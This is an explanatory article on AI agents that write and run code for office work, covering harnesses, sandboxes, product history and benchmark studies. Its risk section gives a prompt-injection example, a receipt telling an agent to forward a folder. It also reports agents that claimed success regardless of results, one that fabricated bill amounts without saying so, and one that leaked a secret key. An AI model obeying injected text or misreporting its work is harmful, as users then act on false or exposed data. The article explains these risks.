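# AI Agents That Write and Run Code for Work Other Than Programming

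## How a language model comes to run programs

An AI *agent* is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing its result and choosing the next. Some agents act mostly by writing computer programs. They run a program, read the result, revise the program and run it again, sometimes over hundreds of steps. This is called *agentic code execution*. AI companies built such agents for software developers, but people soon gave them other work, such as reconciling accounts, pulling figures out of contracts or sorting a folder of old downloads. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both released versions for office work.

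Someone who uses one of these agents may never see a line of code. They ask for a spreadsheet or a tidy folder, and the agent writes and runs a program to produce it. The language model at the centre of the agent can only produce text, so other software has to do everything else, such as running the program and opening files.

### From text to action

A *language model* takes in text and produces more text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it "a machine for continuing text". If you give a model the first lines of a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, it will write the rest. It cannot post the letter or look up the landlord's address in a file on the same computer.

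Models read and write text in small pieces called *tokens*. Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A common word such as "rent" is usually one token, while an unusual surname may be three or four. The model handles each token as a number, which is the token's position in a fixed vocabulary.

The *harness* is the software around a model that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. When someone asks Claude to rename a folder of holiday photographs, the model writes the command and the harness runs it. Programmers used the word before generative AI, in "test harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation "Agent = Model + Harness".

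Not everyone uses that equation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses "agent" and "harness" to mean the same thing. The equation is more useful because it separates the model from the harness, and the two fail in different ways. A model can write a bad command, and a harness can give a sound model access to files it should not reach.

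The model sends commands to the harness as *tool calls*. A tool call is a single request for the harness to do something, such as open the March bank statement or run a script that adds up its third column. The harness gives the model a list of the available tools beforehand, with each tool's name, a short description and the details that a request must contain. The most general of these tools in Codex is the *shell*, a text interface through which people or programs give commands to a computer. Typing "ls" into a shell, for instance, lists the files in a folder, much as double-clicking on the folder would. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, the folder in which to run it and a time limit. A shell command can start almost any program on the machine, including one that the model has just written.

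Bolin describes the cycle that connects these parts. Codex first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. It contains general instructions, the list of tools, a note on permissions, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then either answers the user or makes a tool call. If it makes a call, Codex runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers the user without making another tool call, and control returns to the user.

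In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The model first requests the command that prints the README. Codex runs it, and the file's text becomes part of the next prompt, so the model can write an edit that fits the existing text. The model ends with a message saying that the diagram is in place, but the main result is the change to the file. This change is a *side effect*, meaning a change that an agent makes to files, accounts or other systems, as opposed to the answer it returns.

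Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query, including tool outputs, so the prompt grows with each step. It can't grow indefinitely because every model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text, input and output combined, it can take into account at one time. Ten years of bank statements, pasted in full, might exceed it. Bolin notes that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls for a single request, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

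*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines a harness as a system that gives the model exactly the context it needs at every step. This definition explains much of harness design, but it fits one important component, the sandbox, badly. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. If a user gives a sandboxed agent access to a folder of receipts, the agent can't reach the family photographs in the next folder. This limit is mainly there to protect the photographs, and only incidentally keeps irrelevant material away from the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a broader definition that fits better, in which the harness also determines which tools the model may call, how the system recovers from failures and when it must stop.

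A sandbox may also not cover every tool an agent uses. The one in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Users can attach tools from other suppliers, such as a connection to a company database, and Bolin writes that those tools must enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore run all its scripts inside a sandbox and still change something outside it through an attached tool.

### From Python snippets to office work

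Chatbots began to run code in 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature called Code Interpreter. The model could write a snippet of Python, a common programming language, have it run in a closed workspace separate from the user's computer, and use the output in its reply. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, credits OpenAI with pioneering this pattern. Running code let a chatbot calculate an answer, such as the average of a column of figures, instead of producing a likely-looking number.

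Language models had previously used code to do calculations during a conversation. In 2024, researchers built agents that used code to act, as in the CodeAct experiment. The model wrote Python, where earlier agents had picked from a fixed menu of functions, and it used the output of one script to write the next.

The coding agents of 2025 let language models run programs on the user's own machine. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) dates the first release of Codex to April 2025 and describes it as limited in scope and available only through a command line. (OpenAI had earlier used the name Codex for a model that generated code but was not an agent.) Anthropic's Claude Code dates from the same year, and Google had a similar agent called Gemini CLI. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Claude Code and Codex give a model access to the file system,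 a shell and web search, and let it edit many files at once. These tools are not specific to programming, and an agent can use them on a folder of invoices as well as on a folder of source code.

These tools stayed among programmers largely because people had to use them from a terminal, the plain text window in which a shell runs, and most office workers have never opened one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by a large group of universities and companies, describes Claude Code and Gemini CLI as tools for developers who delegate coding tasks from a terminal.

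Anthropic has given two accounts of why it built Cowork, its agent for work other than programming. The launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), says that developers took up Claude Code for programming and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else". The product page, *Claude Cowork*, begins with Anthropic's own non-technical teams, such as Marketing and Data, which "started bypassing" the chat interface in favour of Claude Code because it could handle long jobs like mining data or building small tools. It adds that Anthropic saw the same pattern outside the company. The two accounts are compatible, but both are a seller's explanation of its own product, and neither includes numbers. Johnston and colleagues, most of them OpenAI employees, found a similar pattern in data from Codex, where the fastest growth in 2026 was among people other than software developers.

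Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 under the slogan "Claude Code for the rest of your work". *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) described an agent that could read, analyse, alter and create files on a user's computer. Anthropic first offered it as a "research preview", an early trial release, only to Apple computer users on plans at $100 or $200 a month. It extended Cowork to cheaper plans and business plans within two weeks, and to Windows in February. The user picks a folder, states a task and leaves Claude to plan and carry it out. Anthropic's examples were renaming and sorting downloads, turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses and drafting a report from scattered notes.

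Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, tried Claude Cowork on launch day. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes how he asked it to look through a folder of draft blog posts from the last three months, check which ones he had already published and suggest those closest to ready. Cowork first ran a one-line shell command that listed every text file in the folder changed within 90 days, and found 46. It then ran 44 separate web searches against his site and returned a short list of unpublished drafts. Willison was pleased with the result, though one suggestion, a guide to upgrading some software, had already appeared in that software's documentation, where a search of his blog could not find it.

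The command also contained an unfamiliar folder address, from which Willison guessed that Cowork was working in a sandbox. He then had Claude Code reverse-engineer the app, and it found that Cowork starts a separate operating system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Willison had long called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He concluded that Cowork was regular Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox already set up for people who do not know what a sandbox is. Anthropic also wrote that Cowork shares Claude Code's foundations. The advance of January 2026 was therefore to make a method that programmers had been using for most of a year accessible to other people.

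Willison also expected OpenAI to follow, and it did so in stages. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced agents that ran on Codex and that a team could set up once and share. Suggested uses included preparing reports and answering messages. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) presented Codex itself as a tool for all professions, and reported that knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, made up about a fifth of its users. The report published with it, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), argues that office software made documents easy to produce but left people spending their days searching for information, coordinating with colleagues and waiting for approval. It compares Codex's role in the office to that of the electric motor at each machine in the factory.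 The report ends with recommendations to governments and reads as advocacy. The June publications added a new audience and a sales argument for Codex, but no new mechanism.

Five weeks later, on 9 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent built with Codex technology. It uses a user's files and connected apps to make documents, slides and spreadsheets, and can work for hours at a time when needed. The separate Codex app merged into the ChatGPT desktop app the same day. Willison found that "ChatGPT Work" was two products, one that runs in OpenAI's cloud and one that works on the user's own computer. The second struck him as Codex re-skinned for non-developers, and he had had a similar impression of Cowork.

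By the autumn of 2026 the two companies had arranged their products differently. Anthropic was merging its chatbot and its agent. Its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced the merger for individual subscribers, which began in September, and *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) extended it to large organisations on 23 October. Every conversation now starts as a chat. When a task needs code or files, Claude carries on in a cloud environment that Anthropic manages, and the work continues after the user closes the laptop. In January the virtual machine still ran on the user's laptop. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November announce a trial version of "computer use" for business plans, which lets Claude see a user's screen and operate the desktop programs that the user allows. They also introduce a new form of project in which people hand over a stream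 of related work in a single conversation.

OpenAI still has its users choose between Chat, Work and Codex, and the choice affects which model they get. OpenAI's release notes for 26 October list a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as available in Work and Codex but not in Chat. The model's successor also serves both Codex, the tool for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, the office version, and OpenAI's guide to it, *GPT-6.2*, covers the two together.

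## What separates open-ended agents from short code-execution features

A *short code-execution feature*, such as ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, is a chatbot function that runs one or a few snippets in a closed workspace to answer a single request. ChatGPT could run Python this way two years before the Codex agent appeared. Agents also run snippets, often in a sandbox, so they differ from these features in degree, across five properties of the work.

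| Property | Short code-execution feature | Agentic code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | One script, or a few | Tens or hundreds of commands |
| Who chooses the next step | The user, by sending another message | The model, after reading the last result |
| Whether files and state persist | The workspace soon disappears | Files stay, and later steps build on them |
| How far the actions reach | Uploaded copies in a closed workspace | The user's own files, the network, accounts |
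| Who decides that the task is finished | The user, on reading the answer | The model, by making no more tool calls |

"State" here means what a running program holds in memory, such as a table it has loaded. No particular number of steps separates open-ended agents from short code-execution features, and a system can resemble an open-ended agent in one property but not in another.

Other definitions of agents also work by degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) puts agents on a single scale, where users give less input and developers write less of the code as the level rises. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects many such scales. A single scale is awkward here because a system can easily have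 one property without another. A payroll program runs thousands of steps and moves real money, but it doesn't choose any of the steps itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each system a profile on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The five properties in the table form the same kind of profile, but they describe work done with programs.

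### Two hundred receipts

Suppose a consultant returns from several months of travel and needs to turn a folder of 200 receipts into an expense report. Some of the receipts are PDFs from airlines and hotels, some are scans, and some are photographs of restaurant bills.

With a short code-execution feature, she does most of the work herself. She opens each receipt, types the date, category and amount into a table, and skips any duplicates. Then she uploads the table and asks for totals by category. The model writes a script of perhaps six lines that loads the table, groups the rows and adds up the amounts, then replies with the totals. The script runs on a copy, so nothing on her computer changes. According to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's current documentation for developers, the workspace expires after 20 minutes without use, and its data can't be recovered after that.

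With an agent, she picks the folder, adds a bank statement and asks for an expense report. The following run is invented, but its steps are ordinary. The agent lists the folder, compares the contents of the 200 files and sets aside 9 exact copies, mostly PDFs that she downloaded twice. Of the remaining 191, 131 are PDFs whose text a script can extract directly. The other 60 are scans and photographs, so the agent installs an optical character recognition program, which turns pictures of text into text, and writes a script to run it on all 60. The script stops with an error at the first photograph from her phone, because the phone saves pictures in a format that the program can't open. The agent reads the error message, adds a line that converts such pictures first, and runs the script again.

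The agent now has 191 dates and amounts to compare with the bank statement. Of these, 178 match a payment. Three are exactly a hundred times too large because the text reader missed a decimal point, so the agent checks the images and corrects them. Four are photographs of paper bills that the restaurant also sent by email. The bank shows only one charge for each meal, so the agent leaves the photographs out. The last six match nothing and may be cash payments, so the agent marks them for her to check. It then writes a workbook with 187 expenses and reports that it has finished.

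Nobody could have written down this sequence beforehand. The agent needed a text reader for the scans, and it found the four hidden duplicates only because it compared the receipts with the bank statement. Comparing the files alone would have missed them, because a photograph and a PDF of the same bill have no data in common. The consultant who typed out her own table made the same decisions, probably without thinking of them as decisions.

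When a coding agent lacks something it needs, it can install a package. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, describe this flexibility as what distinguishes coding agents from agents with a fixed set of tools. Short code-execution features often don't allow packages to be installed. Google's documentation for Gemini's feature, *Code execution*, suggests using it to add up the items on a receipt, but users can't install more libraries.

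People have given agents real versions of this task. Duke University's *What Claude Cowork Actually Does and What It Doesn't* (2026) contrasts uploading files one at a time in a browser with giving Cowork a folder of PDFs, which it worked through by itself. In Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026), the reporter had Cowork search a month of email for receipts, save them to a folder and total them in a spreadsheet. Cowork was slow, but the reporter found the result accurate.

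### Hard cases

When a chatbot's script fails, the model may rewrite it three times before it runs. Google's feature allows up to five such rewrites and limits each run to 30 seconds. On a strict reading, the chatbot is an agent for about a minute, because each rewrite depends on the last result. But it is still a short code-execution feature with some persistence in the everyday sense of the word, and it is hardly closer to an open-ended agent on any of the five properties. It takes four steps where it might have taken one, and the model chooses only how to repair the script, while the user still decides what happens next.

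OpenAI's version is closer to agentic code execution. It sets no such limit on rewrites, and it accepts photographs and zipped folders. The consultant could upload all 200 receipts and let the model work through them, including the duplicates. That would be agentic in the number and choice of steps but not in reach, because the model would have only copies of her files.

A long batch job is the opposite case. Every night a company's computer might collect the day's receipts, extract the amounts, post them to the accounts and email a summary. The job has many steps, keeps its files and changes real accounts, but a programmer fixed the order of the steps months ago. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and an agent if the model directs its own process. The job is therefore a workflow, even if a language model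 reads each receipt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Some batch jobs do adapt as they run. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes scientific software that picks its next simulation based on the last one. Its programmers still wrote the rules for that choice. When an agent runs the campaign, it may decide to modify the simulation code or collect a different kind of evidence, so its steps can be charted only after the work is over. A job therefore seems best classed as a workflow if someone could have charted its steps beforehand, including every branch, and as open-ended agent work if not.

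*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) points to evidence that well-designed fixed workflows are often faster and more accurate than agents that choose each step as they go. It also tests a method in which a model studies records of successful agent runs and writes a fixed Python program to do the same task. If the consultant's receipts look much the same every month, she would do well to have the agent write such a program once and reuse it.

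An agent that only clicks on screens can have all five properties to a high degree, but its work is not agentic code execution because it writes no programs. Agents that only click are getting hard to find. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the XLANG Lab, includes an expense claim for a conference trip and a talk. The agent had to find receipts in an inbox, check them against a bank account and fill in a form on a third website. One run, which scored 0.76 out of 1, took 493 steps. Most were clicking and typing in five applications, but at step 274 the agent opened a terminal and ran a Python script to assemble the three attachments.

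*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave the same claim to an agent that could act only through shell commands. The agent wrote an 18-line script that opens an email by its subject line and a 12-line script that searches the bank's transactions, and called them 13 times in all. It used 163 commands and scored 0.88. These are single runs in different harnesses, so the difference in score may have little to do with the scripts.

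Agents tend to use code even when they can click. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents on 16 work tasks and found a 93.8% rate of program use among the agents, including on design tasks where people worked visually. But code should count as agentic code execution only if it takes over some of the work, as the bank-search script did. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model outside the Claude family clicked by writing a line of Python that moved the mouse, which does no more than a click would.

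The five properties are best applied to the programs an agent runs rather than to the product as a whole. Suppose an agent spends an hour researching and drafting a grant application, then runs one line of code to check that the summary is under 300 words. The product is plainly an agent, but its code took one step, read one file and saved nothing, so this is an agent that made brief use of code. If the properties were applied to the whole product, almost every agent would qualify, since almost all can run a script.

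### How far the two overlap in practice

OpenAI's usage data shows that the two kinds of product overlap. Johnston and colleagues call Codex agentic and ChatGPT conversational, but add that the distinction is "not absolute". In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, where a turn is one user message and everything the system does in response. About two in five Codex turns therefore used no tool. These figures predate the launch of ChatGPT Work, which would blur the comparison further.

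Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency. A turn with a single web search counts the same as a turn with 300 shell commands, and the percentages also include tools unrelated to code. The gap between the products in agentic code execution is probably wider than 60 to 22, but these figures can't confirm that.

The same researchers also draw the line by what people ask for. Codex users mostly hand over a piece of work, such as drafting a document or analysing data, while an earlier study found that nearly half of ChatGPT prompts ask for information or advice. This describes the users well but doesn't separate the systems, because short code-execution features also take on pieces of work, such as adding up an uploaded table.

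### Which property creates which risk

An agent that takes many steps has more chances to make a mistake than a script that adds up a column. Anthropic warns of higher costs and "compounding errors" in agents. If each of 200 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole run succeeds only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). Real agents do better because they can catch some mistakes, as the consultant's agent did with the decimal points.

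When the model chooses the next step, nobody can review the plan before the work begins. What the agent reads can also change which step it chooses. Suppose one of the 200 receipts contains the words "forward this folder to the following address". A batch job would at worst store the sentence in the wrong column, because it has no step for forwarding folders. An agent might forward the folder. This is *prompt injection*, in which text placed in material that an agent reads is mistaken for a command.

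Persistence is useful. When Lu and colleagues told their agent not to create or change files by command, its average score on *OSWorld 2.0* fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. But saved files preserve mistakes as well as results. If the agent writes a misread amount into its list of expenses, every later script that reads the list will use the wrong amount. By then the harness may have shortened the conversation and removed any sign that the amount came from a blurred photograph.

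The damage an agent can do depends mostly on what it can access. An agent working in the original folder can ruin the receipts themselves, while a script in a closed workspace can ruin only a copy. Lu and colleagues warn that direct changes to files and settings may be irreversible, and they leave automatic ways of undoing them to future work. An agent with network access can also expose private information. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent published a software project online with a secret access key still inside it.

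Reach is also the easiest of the five properties for a user to change. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation authorises it to do, and predicts that most applications will stay at levels where agents act only when called on or work under human supervision. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The consultant can give a very capable agent a copy of her folder and no access to her email, and it will still produce the workbook.

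The remaining risk is a *silent error*, a wrong result that produces no error message, and it comes from letting the model decide when the task is finished. Ivanov and colleagues tested agents on business software and found that they "almost always reported success", whether or not the result was right. Unlike a failed script, a breach of company policy usually produces no error message. Wang and colleagues saw a worse case, in which an agent from 2025 could not read a set of bills saved as images, so it made up plausible amounts, put them in a spreadsheet and delivered it without mentioning the problem. Made-up amounts are easier to notice when a user asks only for the total of her own table, because she has already seen the receipts.

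Letting a separate checker decide whether work is ready to submit has its own drawbacks. Lu and colleagues tried this on a six-slide editing task. Working alone, the agent finished in 42 steps with full marks. In another run, it could submit only after a second model approved the work. The checker failed to reach a verdict three times, and the run reached its 300-step limit with the slides almost finished but not submitted.

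## Why programs help with work that is not programming

Many agents work from a fixed list of tools. A travel-booking agent might have one tool that searches for flights and another that reserves hotel rooms. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, usually in JSON, a format that pairs labels with values ("city" with "Lisbon"). A shell can also be on the list, but one shell command can start a program that carries out dozens of steps, including calls to the other tools if the harness allows it.

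### Twenty travel budgets

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked which members of a team of 20 exceeded their travel budget last quarter. The agent has one tool that lists the team, one that returns a person's expenses for a quarter, and one that returns the budget for a staff grade.

With separate tool calls, the model requests the team list and then makes 20 requests for expenses. If the team spans four grades, it makes four more requests for budgets, bringing the total to 25. Each expense request returns 50 to 100 lines of flights, hotels and meals. The model has to read every line, add up each person's expenses and compare the total with the budget for that person's grade.

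With code, the model writes one script of fewer than 30 lines. The script fetches the team list, the expenses and the budgets, adds up each person's spending and prints the names of the two or three people over the limit, which the model then reads.

| | Separate tool calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls the model makes | 25 | 1 |
| Requests that reach the company's systems | 25 | 25 |
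| Expense lines that enter the context window | 1,000 to 2,000 | None |
| What adds up the expenses | The model | Python |

The saving in time is smaller than 25 to 1, because many models can now request several tools at once. Such a model could fetch the team list, request all the expenses and budgets together, and then answer. It would still have to read every line and do the sums itself.

Anthropic's script adds up everything a person claimed and compares the total with the travel limit, so it would wrongly count a laptop claimed that quarter as travel. A model reading the expense lines might have noticed the mistake. Anthropic advises against this method when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results, and says it brings little benefit for quick lookups.

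### What a program adds

The travel script contains a loop, which repeats the same steps for each person, and a condition, which prints a name only if the total is over the limit. Without code, the model has to write out the same request 20 times, with a different name each time, and make 20 separate comparisons.

A program can also use the result of one operation as the input to the next. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a user asks an agent to take a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. If the agent makes separate calls, the model reads the transcript as the result of the first call, then writes it out in full as the input to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes in copying. A script passes the transcript from one service to the other without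 the model reading it.

Keeping data out of the context window helps even when the model needs part of it. In Anthropic's example, a script picks out the relevant rows from a spreadsheet of 10,000 and prints five of them. The same method can protect privacy, because a harness can replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them and restore the real ones when the script sends them on.

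Programs also calculate exactly. Language models are often good at working out the steps of a calculation but unreliable at the arithmetic. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that use code, describes a division of labour in which the model proposes a procedure and the harness executes it. Python will add up 2,000 amounts correctly every time, but the total will still be wrong if it is given the wrong amounts.

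Finally, an agent that can write programs can make a tool that nobody supplied. Fu and colleagues list temporary tools among the things that agents create during a task. The consultant's agent, for example, installed a text reader for her scanned receipts. An agent can also save a working script and reuse it, just as it can keep notes in files.

### CodeAct, an early test

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these advantages make a difference. It compared CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing Python, with actions written as JSON or as text in a fixed format, across 17 models.

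The main test had 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing. Most tasks needed several calls to several tools, and a model had ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, 5.5 on average against 7.6 with JSON. The paper's summary gives the gain as up to 20%, which fits this model, but one version of GPT-3.5 gained 24 points over JSON.

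Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. One of the ties was with Llama 2 13B, which solved no tasks in any format. Anthropic's Claude Instant did better with JSON than with code, at 31.7% against 20.7%.

In a simpler test, where each task took a single call, the same GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Code's advantage on the longer tasks therefore probably came from loops and combined steps, not from GPT-4 knowing Python better than JSON. The ten-turn limit may also have helped code, since an agent that makes separate calls runs out of turns sooner.

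### A computer with three tools

CodeAct supplied hand-made tools for each kind of task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested how much a nearly empty computer helps with questions that are not about programming. In their set-up, called LLM-in-Sandbox, the model gets a sandbox with Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access. The model has three tools: one to run shell commands, one to view and edit files, and one to end the task.

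Each run follows almost the same cycle as Codex. The researchers first put any documents the task requires into the sandbox. The model then makes one tool call at a time until it calls the tool that ends the task or reaches 100 turns. The researchers read its answer from a file. They instruct the model to calculate with programs instead of in words, and to explore freely.

Cheng and colleagues tested seven models in six domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. They compared each model's score with a sandbox to its score when it answered directly. Because the models could search the internet, the researchers reworded the questions to stop them from finding the answers online.

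In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. It first installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because it clashed with another library. By its eighth turn it was installing Java, which it needed for a different program. It then found and installed OPSIN, which converts chemical names into structures, although the researchers had not supplied or mentioned it. On turn 18 it ran OPSIN on its list of names.

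A program can easily count characters, which is hard for a model that reads text as tokens. In one instruction-following task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with exactly the same number of characters and no words in common. It wrote a script to check its draft and found that the sentences were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and repeated the word "the". It then wrote a second script that tried combinations of sentence parts and found 363 sets that met both conditions.

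### Gains and losses

The full results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports substantial gains for strong models across all six domains. This table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when it had the sandbox.

| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
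| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 cases. In mathematics, GPT-5 went from 87.8% to 97.9%. Qwen3-Coder gained the most, 15.5 points, but it started from only 26.0%. Several of the smaller gains mean little. GPT-5's half-point gain in chemistry, for example, amounts to two questions out of 450.

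The losses were sometimes large. GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine, which is 34 more wrong answers out of 500. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from the sandbox and weak ones do not. But their case studies define strong models as those that do better with the sandbox than without it, so the conclusion is partly true by definition.

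Part of the pattern comes from how the models used the computer. In mathematics, the stronger models ran calculations in 43.4% of their turns. In biomedicine, they stopped after 6.5 turns on average, the fewest in any domain, and the researchers suggest that the models didn't make full use of the computer. Medical exam questions may also offer little to compute. Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many turns as the other models but ran calculations in only 2.9% of them, and the researchers describe it as wandering.

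### Where the token savings come from

The paper also reports that the sandbox cut token use by up to a factor of eight. The largest saving was on long documents, where each set of reports totals about 100,000 tokens. A model without a sandbox has to read the whole set in its prompt, but a model with one can search the files for a keyword and read only the lines around each match. Qwen3-Coder used 12,900 tokens per question this way instead of 102,900, though its score fell slightly.

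In the other five domains, the sandbox usually increased token use because every command and its output add text. DeepSeek used 3,600 tokens per chemistry question without the sandbox and 22,000 with it. Across the five domains combined, the four models measured used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens with the sandbox as without it. Someone with questions about long reports would therefore save money by giving a model a sandbox, while someone with short questions would probably spend more.

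Putting the documents in files also affected accuracy. With the sandbox, Claude scored 61.8% when the reports were in files but only 11.9% when they were in the prompt. The researchers capped each of these runs at about 131,000 tokens, so putting the reports in the prompt left Claude little room to work. Claude scored 60.5% without a sandbox, so files seem to have made the sandbox usable for long documents more than they improved the answers.

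### What training in the sandbox changed

Cheng and colleagues then trained two of the models inside the sandbox by *reinforcement learning*, rewarding a model when its final answer was right. The training tasks were questions about texts such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news, and none were programming problems. The researchers stored the texts as files, sometimes alongside irrelevant ones, so the model had to look for what it needed.

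After training in the sandbox, Qwen3-4B did better with it than without it, whereas before it had done worse. Its mathematics score with the sandbox rose from 32.5% to 53.3%, its chemistry score rose from 49.3% to 63.3%, and the average number of turns it took fell from 23.7 to 7.0. Training on the same questions without a sandbox raised its mathematics score with the sandbox only to 33.1%, and training in the sandbox with the texts in the prompt raised it only to 37.7%. The model seems to have learned mainly how to use a computer, rather than more mathematics.

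Some of this carried over to work without the sandbox. Qwen3-4B's mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%, and its answers contained almost twice as many phrases like "let's verify". Qwen3-Coder, which could already use a sandbox well, changed less. It gained 12.2 points on long documents with the sandbox but lost 2.3 on instruction following.

### Newer models

All seven models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of code with JSON on 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, both current in July 2026. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored 73.5% with JSON and 84.1% with code.

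Across all 14 models, though, code averaged slightly lower than JSON (77.0% against 78.6%) because three OpenAI models did very badly with code. They wrote the two characters that stand for a line break instead of starting a new line, so any script longer than one line failed. One of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, came out seven months after GPT-5, which did not make this mistake, although Patel and colleagues describe all three as older models.

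Code's advantage grew with longer tasks. On chains of 12 or more calls, where each call depends on the one before, code was 18.8 points ahead. Patel and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make many independent lookups at once. With JSON, it made every call when asked for up to 70, began leaving some out at 72, and never completed all 100. With code, it completed all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 100 with either method, so the limit is specific to some models rather than inherent in JSON.

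The tools in this test were imitations that only returned their inputs, so the results show whether a model makes the right calls, but not whether it can use what a real tool returns.

### Many connected services

Office work often involves several services, such as email, a calendar and a billing system. Agents commonly reach them through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Many harnesses load the descriptions of all connected tools into the context window before work begins. In one illustrative example from Anthropic, letting the agent look up only the tools it needs and call them from code reduces usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

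Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, compared code with separate tool calls, using three publicly downloadable models and 12 simulated services, including chat, billing and a calendar. Code reduced token use by 70% to 90%. It also raised the share of tasks completed from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano. The improvement for the third model, Gemma 4, was too small to support a conclusion.

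Part of this saving came from searching for tools instead of loading every description. To separate that from the effect of writing code, Rai had another model pick a short list of tools for both versions. Qwen still completed 98.3% of the tasks with code, against 82.4% with separate calls, and used about a third of the tokens. In a small test with 2,000 tools, the descriptions alone overflowed the context window and the agent that made separate calls failed all ten tasks, while the agent that wrote code completed nine.

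To write a script, however, a model has to plan for results it has not yet seen, whereas a model that makes one call at a time sees each result before deciding what to do with it. Rai had written short notes for the models on what each tool returns, such as a list or a single record. Without these notes, Nemotron's success rate with code fell from 55.5% to 16.0% and Gemma's from 89.1% to 66.4%, which left both below their rates with separate calls. Qwen's rate barely changed.

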